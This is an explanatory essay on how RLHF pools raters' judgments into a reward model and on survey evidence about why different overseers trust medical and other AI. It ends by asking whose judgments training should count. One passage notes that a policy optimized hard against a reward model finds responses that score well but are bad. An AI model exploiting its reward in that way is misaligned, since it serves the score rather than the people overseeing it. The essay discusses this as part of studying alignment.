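# When overseers trust AI for different reasons: whose judgments should training optimize?

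## Overseers, trust and the reward that training optimizes

Chatbots and similar AI models learn much of their behavior from human judgment. A developer first trains a model to predict text from a very large collection of writing. In the next stages, called post-training, people compare the model's responses and pick the better one, and training makes responses like the chosen ones more likely. This method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several used in post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version September 2026) describes it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems.

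The people who judge a model often disagree, and they trust it for different reasons. Some want an explanation, while others want a certificate from an independent body, equal treatment of different groups, or a long record of being right. *Ties of Trust* (Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier studies that link higher trust to transparency, certification labels and the developer's reputation. Standard training combines everyone's judgments into a single score and pushes the model to raise it. Whose judgments that score should represent is a practical question, because the answer changes how the model behaves.

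### Who oversees a model

An overseer is anyone, including an ordinary user, whose judgment of a model's behavior helps to train, approve or restrict it. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that these choices are used to train later models. Paid raters also judge responses, following the developer's written instructions. Domain experts such as doctors judge responses that ordinary raters would struggle to assess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists expert labels among the remedies for a common rating error, the preference for a fluent but wrong answer.

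Developers are also overseers, and they shape the model at more points than anyone else. They choose the questions that raters see, write the rating instructions, decide how hard to push the model toward high scores and decide when to release it. Outside auditors and government testers usually arrive later, when the model is nearly finished. They probe it for dangerous behavior or check it against a standard, and their findings mainly affect whether the developer releases, delays, restricts or repairs the model. An auditor's objection affects training only if the developer turns it into new data or a new rule. A rater may therefore contribute thousands of small comparisons and an auditor a single verdict, and it isn't obvious how to weigh them against each other.

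### Trust, trustworthiness and trust cues

Most researchers start from a definition of trust that comes from the study of organizations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other. Vulnerability is essential to this definition because predictability alone isn't enough for trust. If a manager always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment, and for that reason they won't trust the manager with bad news.

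Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines but defined trust as an attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguished trust from reliance, since an operator may trust an autopilot but lack the time to engage it. *Trust Us* combines the two definitions by treating the attitude as something a person weighs against perceived risk, which produces the willingness to rely. For overseers, the relevant part is the willingness, so trust here means an overseer's willingness to rely on a system or approve it while exposed to harm if it fails.

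A paid rater who produces training data by comparing two answers to a stranger's medical question loses nothing if the chosen answer is wrong. The rater has expressed a preference but, by the definition above, has not trusted anything. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) similarly argues that asking people in an experiment whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness, because nobody is at risk.

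Many factors have been proposed to explain why someone would be willing to take the risk, and Mayer and colleagues reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See matched these to three kinds of information about a machine, which they called performance, purpose and process. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) uses almost the same division for AI and gives examples of what a person might look at in each case.

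| In people (Mayer and colleagues) | In machines (Lee and See) | What a person might look at (Liao and Sundar) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill within a particular domain | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | Accuracy figures |
| Integrity: adherence to principles that the truster accepts | Process: how the system works, and whether its methods suit the task | Explanations of its outputs |
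| Benevolence: wanting to do good to the truster | Purpose: why designers built the system, and whether its use fits their intent | Documentation of its intended use |

Integrity depends on the person judging as much as on the thing judged. In Mayer and colleagues' account, a firm that consistently follows the principle of profit at any cost still lacks integrity according to anyone who rejects that principle. Two overseers can therefore agree on every fact about a model and reach opposite conclusions about whether to trust it.

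Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is about whether the system deserves to be relied on. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, note that some authors use the word for a property of the system and others for people's perception of the system. Only in the first sense can people be wrong about whether a system is trustworthy. Jacovi and Miller define that sense more precisely in terms of a "contract", a stated expectation such as "the answers are correct" or "the system does not discriminate by race". A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, so the same model can deserve trust on accuracy but not on discrimination.

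They then call trust warranted when trustworthiness is what causes it. Suppose a user trusts a diagnostic tool because its interface looks expensive. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since both cost money, but if someone secretly made the model worse, the user's trust would not change. That trust is unwarranted, even when the tool happens to be right. Researchers can therefore test whether trust is warranted by measuring it before and after they make the model better or worse. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

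*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), summarizing earlier work by Schlicker and Langer, points out that nobody can observe trustworthiness directly. People infer it from trust cues, which are observable things they take as signs of trustworthiness. Some cues come from the model itself, like its outputs or an explanation of them. Others come from outside, like an audit, a certificate or other users' reviews. Liao and Sundar stress that a cue can affect people's trust without informing them. Studies they cite found that explanations can lead users to trust a system too much, apparently because users assume that a system with explanations must be capable. A regulator's badge may likewise affect trust because people defer to authority. An overseer's confidence in a cue is therefore weak evidence that the cue is good, though explanations and certificates can still be useful.

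### Preferring a response and relying on a system

Overseers can disagree about which of two responses is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives two examples: one person values a detailed answer that another finds long-winded, and a cautious reply that suits a safety-critical setting may irritate someone making casual conversation. Overseers can also disagree about what would justify relying on the system at all, even when they agree completely about the responses.

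Liao and Sundar describe an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms. Its users include Eric, a patient who likes new technology and has no medical training, and Jessie, a primary care doctor who is wary of AI. Suppose that the app drafts two replies to the same symptoms, and Eric and Jessie both prefer the shorter one. Eric might then be willing to follow the app's advice if it gives reasons he finds sensible. Jessie might refuse until she has seen how often the app was right about patients like hers. Eric is looking for what Jacovi and Miller call intrinsic trust, which rests on a reasoning process that matches the person's idea of good reasoning. Jessie is looking for what they call extrinsic trust, which rests on behavior: test results, performance in real use, or the opinion of an expert who has examined the system. Asking Eric and Jessie to compare another thousand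 pairs of replies would not reveal this difference.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard pipeline has three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing text. Then they collect comparisons between responses and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores responses. Finally, they train the first model to produce responses that score well. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 prompts for the third. Pipelines have since grown longer, and some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons.

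Each comparison starts from a prompt and two candidate responses. A rater picks one. To turn many such picks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Here x is the prompt, and y and y′ are the two responses. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. r(x, y) is the score, or reward, of response y to prompt x, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If y scores 1 point higher, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. If y scores 2 points higher, the probability is about 88%.

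Fitting reverses this by estimating the scores from recorded choices. The reward model is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. For each recorded choice, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. With a 1-point gap, the penalty is 0.31 when a rater picks the favored response and 1.31 when a rater picks the other. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. If 73 of 100 choices went to y and 27 to y′, and nothing else constrained the scores, the best gap would be almost exactly 1. The result is a pooled reward, which is one score fitted to everyone's judgments together, without recording who gave them.

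The last step treats the model being trained as a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Developers look for the policy that achieves the highest value of

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the new policy and π₀ is the model as it stood before this step. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward when prompts x come from the training set and responses y come from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has drifted: it is the average, over the same prompts and responses, of the logarithm of the probability that π gives a response divided by the probability that π₀ gave it. It is zero when the two policies agree. The number β sets the price of drifting, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. (Some authors put 1/β in its place, in which case a larger β allows more drift.) The penalty is there because the reward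 model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint will find responses that score well and are bad.

For a fixed prompt, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Take two responses that are equally likely at the start and differ by 1 point in reward. With β = 1, the trained model gives the better-scoring one 73% of the time, the same as its share of the raters' choices. With β = 0.1, it gives that response more than 99.99% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a small gap in reward can become a very large gap in behavior. Here, the preference of a 27% minority almost disappears from the model's behavior because of a parameter that most people would take for a technical setting.

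### What the record leaves out

The 73 choices against 27 could come from raters who all lean the same way but waver, each picking y about three times in four, or from two camps, one that always picks y and one that never does. The Bradley–Terry fit is the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues describe the assumption behind it, which is that annotators are interchangeable and conflict between them is noise around a shared truth. They also show that where the conflict is real, fitting the reward amounts to running an election, and they identify the voting rule it follows under idealized conditions.

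The fitted score also has no level at which a response becomes good enough. Adding 5 points to every score leaves every probability above unchanged, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. An overseer's sign-off, the yes-or-no decision to rely on a behavior or approve it, depends on that overseer's own threshold. Pairwise choices don't reveal that threshold, so a rater who found both responses unacceptable can leave the same record as one who would have accepted either.

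Training tends to discard even the strength of raters' preferences. Raters often grade how much better one response is than another, but Lambert reports that the common practice is to reduce these grades to a winner and a loser. Meta used the grades to train Llama 2 but dropped them for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

Some datasets keep more information about annotators and their reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) released 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Of the annotations, 44% include a written explanation of the choice. By contrast, *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of datasets for detecting hate speech, found that more than half did not report annotators' demographics and that most merged several people's labels into one.

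Knowing who gave which answer can change the outcome. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded choices are not real preferences, since people will answer questions they have no opinion on. When they removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They could run that check only because the data linked each answer to an annotator. In the standard pipeline, the reward model receives a prompt, a winning response and a losing one, but not who chose the winner or why. If the 27 dissenters were doctors who had spotted a dangerous error, their choices would look just like those of 27 people who were not paying attention.

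## What different overseers look for before they trust

Training data rarely include overseers' reasons for trusting an AI, so researchers have studied those reasons through surveys, interviews and experiments with hypothetical choices. Much of this work is in medicine, because patients, doctors and regulators all influence whether a system is adopted. People differ in what they look for, but age, gender and even professional role predict those differences less well than one might expect. The decision at stake often matters more.

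### What sways patients

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic where a booth photographs their rash and an AI model makes the first diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits, chose one from each pair and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis, which produced 36,000 rated visits. The researchers randomly varied six features: the AI's skill compared with doctors, the data behind it, the presence of a clinician, and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by the Mayo Clinic (a well-known American medical center) and by the local hospital. With this method, called a conjoint experiment, researchers infer what matters to people from their choices between combinations of features instead of asking them directly.

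| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect on choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 0.325 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 0.248 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 0.191 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 0.184 |
| Training data representative of the US population | No information about the data | 0.119 |
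| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 0.111 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | 0.111 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | 0.078 |

Each effect is the difference between two choice rates, averaged over all respondents and everything else that varied. Respondents chose one visit from each pair, so they chose half of all visits. An effect of 0.184 for a clinician means they chose about 59% of visits with a clinician and 41% of those without one. The trust ratings followed nearly the same order.

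Skill had the largest effects, but most of the gain came from reaching the level of a general practitioner. An AI at that level beat a worse one by 0.191, while raising it to specialist level added only 0.057, about half the effect of FDA approval. When choosing between two competent systems, the average respondent might therefore care more about approval than about the extra skill. The results on training data are harder to interpret. People liked representative data, but they treated data drawn disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people the same as no information. They may assume that undisclosed data are skewed, or they may not mind the skew.

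The same average can also come from very different groups of people. A respondent who cared only about FDA approval and otherwise picked at random would choose 75% of the approved visits and 25% of the unapproved ones, an effect of 0.5. The reported effect of 0.111 could therefore come from 3,000 people who all lean slightly toward approval, or from 22% who consider nothing else and 78% who ignore it. A pooled reward has the same ambiguity. Respondents' explanations of their first choice suggest some variety, with the two most common reasons being the AI's performance (26%) and the clinician (23%).

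### The ranking changes with the question

Other medical surveys rank similar reasons differently. Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, gave 3,030 people in Germany short descriptions of hospital AI and asked them to rate their support on a seven-point scale. For diagnosis, compared with an AI that made as many mistakes as doctors, support was 0.78 points lower for one that made more and 0.70 points higher for one that made fewer. Support was 0.86 points lower for an AI that doctors could not trace and nobody monitored than for one that doctors could trace and someone constantly monitored. Across its full range, reliability explained more of the variation in answers (up to 10.5%) than transparency did (up to 4%). But the researchers varied traceability and monitoring together, so the 0.86-point difference may reflect a wish for human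 supervision as much as a wish for explanations.

Kühne and colleagues also describe a Danish survey by Ploug and colleagues, in which about 1,000 adults chose between three imaginary hospitals. It mattered most to them that doctors kept the final responsibility, followed by explainability and then whether someone had tested the system for discrimination. Accuracy ranked below all three.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) brings together two results that seem to conflict. In a conjoint survey, dermatology patients gave explainability 26.6% of the total weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before, at 29.5% against 16.0%. In the UK, researchers asked citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who hear evidence and deliberate before answering, to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one. For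 health care, 86–92% of jurors chose the more accurate system, but for criminal justice they leaned toward the more explainable one.

Both results can be right. In a conjoint survey, a feature's weight depends on how widely the researchers let it vary. If every system is about as accurate as a doctor, accuracy can't affect people's choices much, and explanations will look more important. The jurors had to trade accuracy against explanations directly. A patient can want an explanation very much and still refuse to accept a wrong diagnosis to get one. Another survey that Hekler and Buettner cite suggests that accuracy partly makes up for a missing explanation. In that survey, 76.6% of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplainable system that was 90% accurate, and 57.8% were still uncomfortable when accuracy was above 98%.

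Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 UK clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most distrusted their current software because it made too many mistakes. Most also said they would not need to understand a future system if it was highly accurate. One doctor would rather "know less" in clinical practice because staff already have too much to take in. A few disagreed and wanted explanations so they could learn where a system was weak. High accuracy is a demanding condition because nobody can guarantee it for a new system in a new hospital. Until a system has a record, an explanation may be the best substitute for one that doctors can get.

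Whether people put fairness or performance first also depends on the setting. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked respondents which developers should prioritize when they can't have both. More respondents chose performance for disease detection and film recommendations, while more chose fairness for loan screening and targeted advertising. Together with the juries' answers, this suggests that a patient mainly wants the right result, while a loan applicant or a defendant also wants the same treatment as everyone else and some way to object. That reading doesn't obviously explain the results for films and advertisements, though.

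The order changes again when people judge a company instead of a product. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports an experiment with descriptions of AI companies, in which transparency and benevolence raised trust most. Benevolence included asking the public for feedback and acting on it. Reliability and data quality mattered less, because participants assumed the technology worked well enough for their limited use. People seem to give most weight to whatever they have reason to doubt. The American patients' answers fit this pattern, since extra skill counted for less once the AI had matched a general practitioner.

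### Users, builders and policymakers

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 people who use generative AI, 94 who build it or build products with it, and 56 who work on AI policy. Each person picked the two things that matter most in an AI tool. Accuracy and the protection of personal data ranked highest in all three groups, though users stressed accuracy more than the others did. Builders were more likely than users to want to understand how a system works. Policymakers more often wanted to know whether an AI had produced a text, and they gave higher ratings to independent audits and to information about training data.

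The groups differed more in whether they get what they want. Only 28% of users said current transparency practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. These percentages measure satisfaction, so they don't show that users value different things. One cause may be the form in which developers publish information. Only 29% of users had heard of or used system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system's tests and limits, while 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers had.

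Smith and colleagues then asked participants to choose the three features they would find most useful, first for a low-stakes question and then for a more serious case suited to their role. For users, the serious case was a health answer, and the share who wanted a statement of what the system should not be used for rose from 12% to 44%. For builders, it was a choice between AI models, and the share who picked at least one governance feature, such as an audit or a benchmark result, rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers read another chatbot answer, this time about policy, and did not move toward governance features.

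The paper suggests that people apply their professional standards when the task calls for them. In the low-stakes case, all three groups mostly wanted sources, explanations and a sign of how confident the system was. If this holds more widely, an auditor who compares two chatbot answers may judge them as an ordinary user would, and the training data would then miss the reasons that guide an audit.

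An older survey found a clearer gap between developers and the public. Jakesch and colleagues asked three groups to choose the five most important values for AI from a list of 12. After they excluded inattentive participants, the groups consisted of 516 people from a US-representative sample, 607 crowdworkers and 140 AI practitioners. In the public sample, 76% chose safety. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. Crowdworkers, who resemble the paid raters in RLHF, largely agreed with the public.

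Politics may explain part of the gap between developers and the public. In the sample, 52% of practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public, and this accounted for about 27% of the difference in how the two groups rated fairness. The survey also predates ChatGPT and recruited most of its practitioners through Twitter. Smith and colleagues found slight signs of the same pattern in 2026. The builders in their study named fairness as a leading goal of transparency, but didn't put it near the top when describing what they want from the tools they use themselves. Developers may judge the tools they use by a different standard than the ones they make for others.

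Overseers who trust AI for the same reasons can still need different amounts of reassurance. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public rated 71 possible developments in AI. The public rated the risks higher than the experts did (an average of 34.7% against 19.3%) and the benefits lower (−5.2% against 15.3%). An overseer who expects more harm will set a higher threshold for sign-off than one who expects less, even if both want the same kind of evidence.

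People subject to an AI-assisted decision may also want to influence it. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with seven AI practitioners and seven people who had received such decisions, mostly about job applications. Both groups cared about performance, but they disagreed about explanations. Some practitioners thought explanations build trust, while others pointed out that people fly in planes without knowing how they work. The people who had received decisions saw little use in explanations, which they found complex and hard to act on. They wanted a chance to change the result, and one wished to "negotiate" with the system. Practitioners also valued interaction, but as a way to explore what the system could do.

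Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common any of these views is, but they can reveal reasons that a survey left out. For example, the six features that the American patients saw didn't include a way to contest the decision.

### Certificates and their issuers

A certificate helps people who can't check a system themselves, but it requires them to trust the issuer. In Vereschak and colleagues' interviews, five of the seven people who had received AI-assisted decisions said a certificate's value depends on who issues it. One practitioner thought a certificate should be enough on its own if the certifier does the job well, and another doubted that certificates build trust at all. For the American patients too, approval from the FDA or the Mayo Clinic influenced their choices more than approval from the local hospital did. Bracic and colleagues note, however, that only a local check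 can show that the system works in that hospital.

Knowledge of AI also affects what people expect. According to a summary of *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, which interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users, the lay users saw certification more favorably. Both groups wanted independent certifiers, but the experts wanted a new check whenever the system changes, while the lay users preferred a yearly one. Participants interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also expected that what people need from a label would depend on how well they know AI. One proposed that users do the certifying themselves.

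People also disagree about what a certificate can prove. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found in interviews that labels could ease users' worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about performance were harder to settle. Certifiers may give little weight to the explanations that many patients ask for. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) reports interviews with specialists in both certification and explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' decisions understandable. The specialists tended to see explanations either as an incomplete tool for finding faults or as having no use in certification.

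Doctors and regulators have different standards of proof for medical AI. Hekler and Buettner report that more than 90% of physicians in a survey wanted validation information, including evidence that the AI works and a plan for handling bias. In the US, however, about 97% of AI devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. Of 521 authorized AI devices in one analysis, only 22 had been tested in a randomized controlled trial. An FDA clearance can therefore be a sound regulatory decision without giving doctors the evidence they want. The EU's AI Act requires more documentation, including accuracy figures, known risks and performance for particular groups of patients.

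### Patterns that cut across roles

Researchers can also start from people's answers and look for groups afterward. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 22 statements to measure trust in an AI's competence, emotional trust in it, belief in its benevolence and integrity, and a sense of risk. They then used a statistical method called latent profile analysis to group people with similar patterns of answers. Six groups best fit the sample of 1,426 people in China and the US.

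| Profile (Sun and colleagues) | Share | Pattern of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum low-risk trusters | 53.7% | High trust of every kind, little sense of risk |
| Moderate trusters | 24.7% | Middling on all four measures |
| Uncertain distrusters | 7.4% | Moderate trust in competence, low trust otherwise |
| Rational trusters | 6.0% | High trust in competence and integrity, little emotional trust |
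| Full-spectrum distrusters | 4.6% | Low trust of every kind, strong sense of risk |
| Full-spectrum high-risk trusters | 3.7% | High trust of every kind and a strong sense of risk |

Most people's answers rose and fell together. The low-risk trusters, moderate trusters and full-spectrum distrusters make up 83% of the sample and differ mainly in how much they trust. Only the remaining 17% trust in some ways but not others, or trust while also sensing risk. A rational truster might approve a system for its results and be unaffected by a warm manner. A high-risk truster might like and use a system while believing it could do harm, so this person's approval would not mean the system was safe.

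The profiles are a limited guide to overseers because the participants were users, and the study did not compare them with auditors or regulators. Its questions also measured what people believe about AI, not what would persuade them to trust it. Someone can believe that a chatbot is competent and still rely on it for some other reason.

There is only weak evidence that people's reasons for trusting AI follow demographic lines, so a developer may not be able to represent those reasons by balancing a panel of raters by age, gender and education. Kühne and colleagues compared groups by gender, age, education, migration background and health and found only limited differences. People with more education objected more to systems that acted alone and that doctors could not trace, and men objected more to rising costs, but age showed no clear pattern. In the US experiment, women trusted AI visits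 less overall but gave individual features about the same weight as men did. In Jakesch and colleagues' survey, people who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness before performance, although liberal-leaning people were.

These small differences between groups are evidence against the idea that each kind of person has its own reasons for trust, but individuals may still disagree. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, the scenario, the respondent's role and many personal characteristics together explained only 7–15% of the variation in how important people found each value, and 3–8% of the variation in their choices between conflicting values. Some of the rest must be noise, such as careless answers or differences in how people use a rating scale. Some may be disagreement between people who share these characteristics. A panel that matches the population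 on these characteristics could therefore still misrepresent its reasons for trust.

### Imaginary choices and convenient samples

Nearly all of this evidence comes from what people say or from choices without consequences. Nobody in the US experiment stood to suffer from a wrong diagnosis, so respondents were only predicting their trust. They also had a neat list of facts that patients rarely receive in practice, as Bracic and colleagues point out. The researchers add that a rash carries only moderate risk and that people may behave differently outside an online survey.

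People's stated reasons for trusting AI may not match their behavior. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), explanations did not significantly raise lay users' trust, although the users said they understood them. Evidence on certificates is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a study in which labels on AI systems had no effect and another in which seals on shopping websites raised trust. Its title suggests that mathematically proving how an automated financial adviser behaves may change how people invest without changing the trust they report. A developer who relied only on surveys could add an explanation that has no effect, or neglect a safeguard that people would act on without mentioning it.

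Samples are weakest for the overseers with the most influence. The German survey used a random sample of the population. Smith and colleagues found their 56 policymakers mainly through personal contacts and referrals, and Vereschak's team recruited partly among colleagues and friends. The clinicians who discussed electrocardiograms responded to mailing lists or heard about the study by word of mouth. People who volunteer may be unusually interested in AI. The numbers are therefore much more reliable for patients than for developers and policymakers, and for auditors there is hardly any evidence beyond interviews.

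### Different weights and real conflicts

A system can satisfy many of these reasons at once. A medical AI can be accurate, hold FDA approval and work beside a clinician, and none of these features put off the average American respondent. All three groups in the survey by Smith and colleagues rated all 13 transparency features as important, with averages of at least 3.97 out of 5. A certifier who checked a system after every update, and at least once a year, would satisfy both the experts and the lay users. Overseers in these cases want the same things but weight them differently. Their disagreement matters mostly when money, time or staff run short. For example, requiring a clinician to always be present would keep medical AI out of places with few doctors.

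Other reasons for trust do conflict. When fairness and performance conflict, a developer has to give up some of one, and the public sample in Jakesch and colleagues' survey split almost evenly over which. A feature can also reassure one person and alarm another. Most patients wanted a clinician beside the AI, but a job applicant in Vereschak and colleagues' interviews wanted either a human or a machine to decide, never both, because combining them would leave their roles unclear. Adding more human supervision would make that applicant trust the process less. Conflicts over evidence are also hard to settle by adjusting weights, because if two groups trust different certifiers, no single certificate will satisfy both, however strict its tests.

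The hardest cases are overseers who won't trust an AI at all unless it meets a particular condition. In the dermatology survey that Hekler and Buettner describe, 41.6% of patients said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decisions. If they mean this literally, no gain in accuracy will win them over. But they might relent, as most of the citizens' jurors did, once they saw how many more wrong diagnoses would result from requiring an explanation. Most of these experiments can't show which is true, because respondents had to pick one of two visits and couldn't refuse both.

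## Deciding who counts as an overseer, and for what

Overseers whose reasons conflict can't all get what they want, so a developer has to decide whose judgments will count before it collects any. It also has to decide which questions each overseer's judgments will count on and how much weight each judgment gets. Here, standing means an overseer's right to have their judgment count on a particular question. The term comes from law, where it means a person's right to bring a matter before a court.

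A developer decides whose judgments count even if it never discusses the question. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) summarizes an argument by Conitzer and colleagues that pooling different people's feedback into one reward model is already a problem of social choice, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a single decision. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) adds that in ordinary RLHF, the makeup of the rater pool determines how much weight people get. If 80 raters come from one country and 20 from another, and everyone compares the same number of responses, the larger group gets four times the weight, even if no one intended it.

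### Four grounds for standing

One reason to give people standing is that the AI affects them. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) makes a strong case for this. Developers often aim for AI that follows human intentions, or that is helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling object that these aims give too little guidance when several parties have a stake, and that they don't justify the AI's behavior to the people it influences. Because those people hold different values, Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process. On this view, the user is only one of the people with standing. For example, when an employer uses AI to sort job applications, the applicants have the most to lose, even though they don't use the AI themselves.

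Almost everyone is affected by AI a little, which makes it hard to decide who counts as an overseer. ChatGPT alone had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and its answers also reach people who have never used it. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A job applicant would then have more say than a curious bystander. But someone has to measure how strong each claim is, and the people making the claims have a reason to overstate them.

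Knowledge is a better basis for choosing overseers when a question has a right answer. A patient may find a reply about drug doses clear and reassuring without noticing that the dose is dangerous, and asking a thousand more patients would not help. The main objection is that knowing the facts doesn't settle questions of value. An oncologist can estimate how much longer a treatment will keep someone alive, but not how much discomfort the extra time is worth to that person. Baum and Steingrüber (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider the more ambitious proposal of deferring to experts on moral questions too. They compare it with letting the affected people decide, and suggest that neither approach may be enough without the other.

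An advantage of legal or contractual authority is that the people who hold it usually have to answer for their decisions. Voters can remove a government, and patients can complain to a hospital about the chatbot it bought. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that governments are best placed to make laws for AI. But having the right to decide doesn't make someone's decision good or fair. A contract between a developer and an employer gives job applicants no say. Governments can also misuse their authority, for example by demanding that a chatbot avoid criticizing them.

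The last ground for counting people as overseers is that they represent the public. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover the true moral principles. Asking a cross-section of the public is an obvious way to look for such principles, since it reaches people who would never volunteer. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* follows up one of Gabriel's suggestions, which borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose principles without knowing what position in society they will occupy, so they can't favor themselves.

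A representative panel can still treat a minority badly. If 5% of the population would suffer nearly all the harm from a certain kind of mistake, a perfectly representative panel of 100 includes five of them, and the other 95 can outvote them. A panel that matches the population on age and gender may also differ from it in its reasons for trusting AI, as the surveys of patients and the public suggest.

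### Preferences or standards for a role

Developers also have to decide what to ask the people they choose. In RLHF, developers ask people which response they prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that AI should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate the standards. We already judge many human roles this way. For example, a teacher who gave every student the grade they wanted might be popular but would be a bad teacher.

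*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) links this proposal to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that norms should be ones that people in different positions could accept. The proposal also appeals to developers for a practical reason, which is that it's easier to list who has a stake in a medical chatbot than in AI in general. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* likewise suggests that the right principles will vary with the practice and with local customs.

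A faster alternative to real negotiation is to have a language model predict what the affected people would object to. *Measuring AI Accountability* describes a proposal like this, but reports that current simulations don't meet standards of deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. Negotiated standards don't remove the problem of social choice. Halpern and colleagues note that a written set of principles is still made by combining people's preferences, so people disagree about the rules instead of the responses.

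### Written rules and public input

The leading developers already write such rules. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. The 2023 version was a list of short principles, drawn partly from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The January 2026 version is far longer and explains the reasons behind the rules. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it has revised several times. Both developers put their own rules first, and generally rank instructions from businesses that build products on the model above instructions from users. That ranking rests mostly on authority, since the developers own the models and the businesses have contracts with the developers.

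*Bringing AI participation down to scale* describes a method in which a "teacher" model looks for responses that break a constitution's written principles, and its feedback trains another model. A few people who write principles can therefore influence far more training examples than they could rate themselves.

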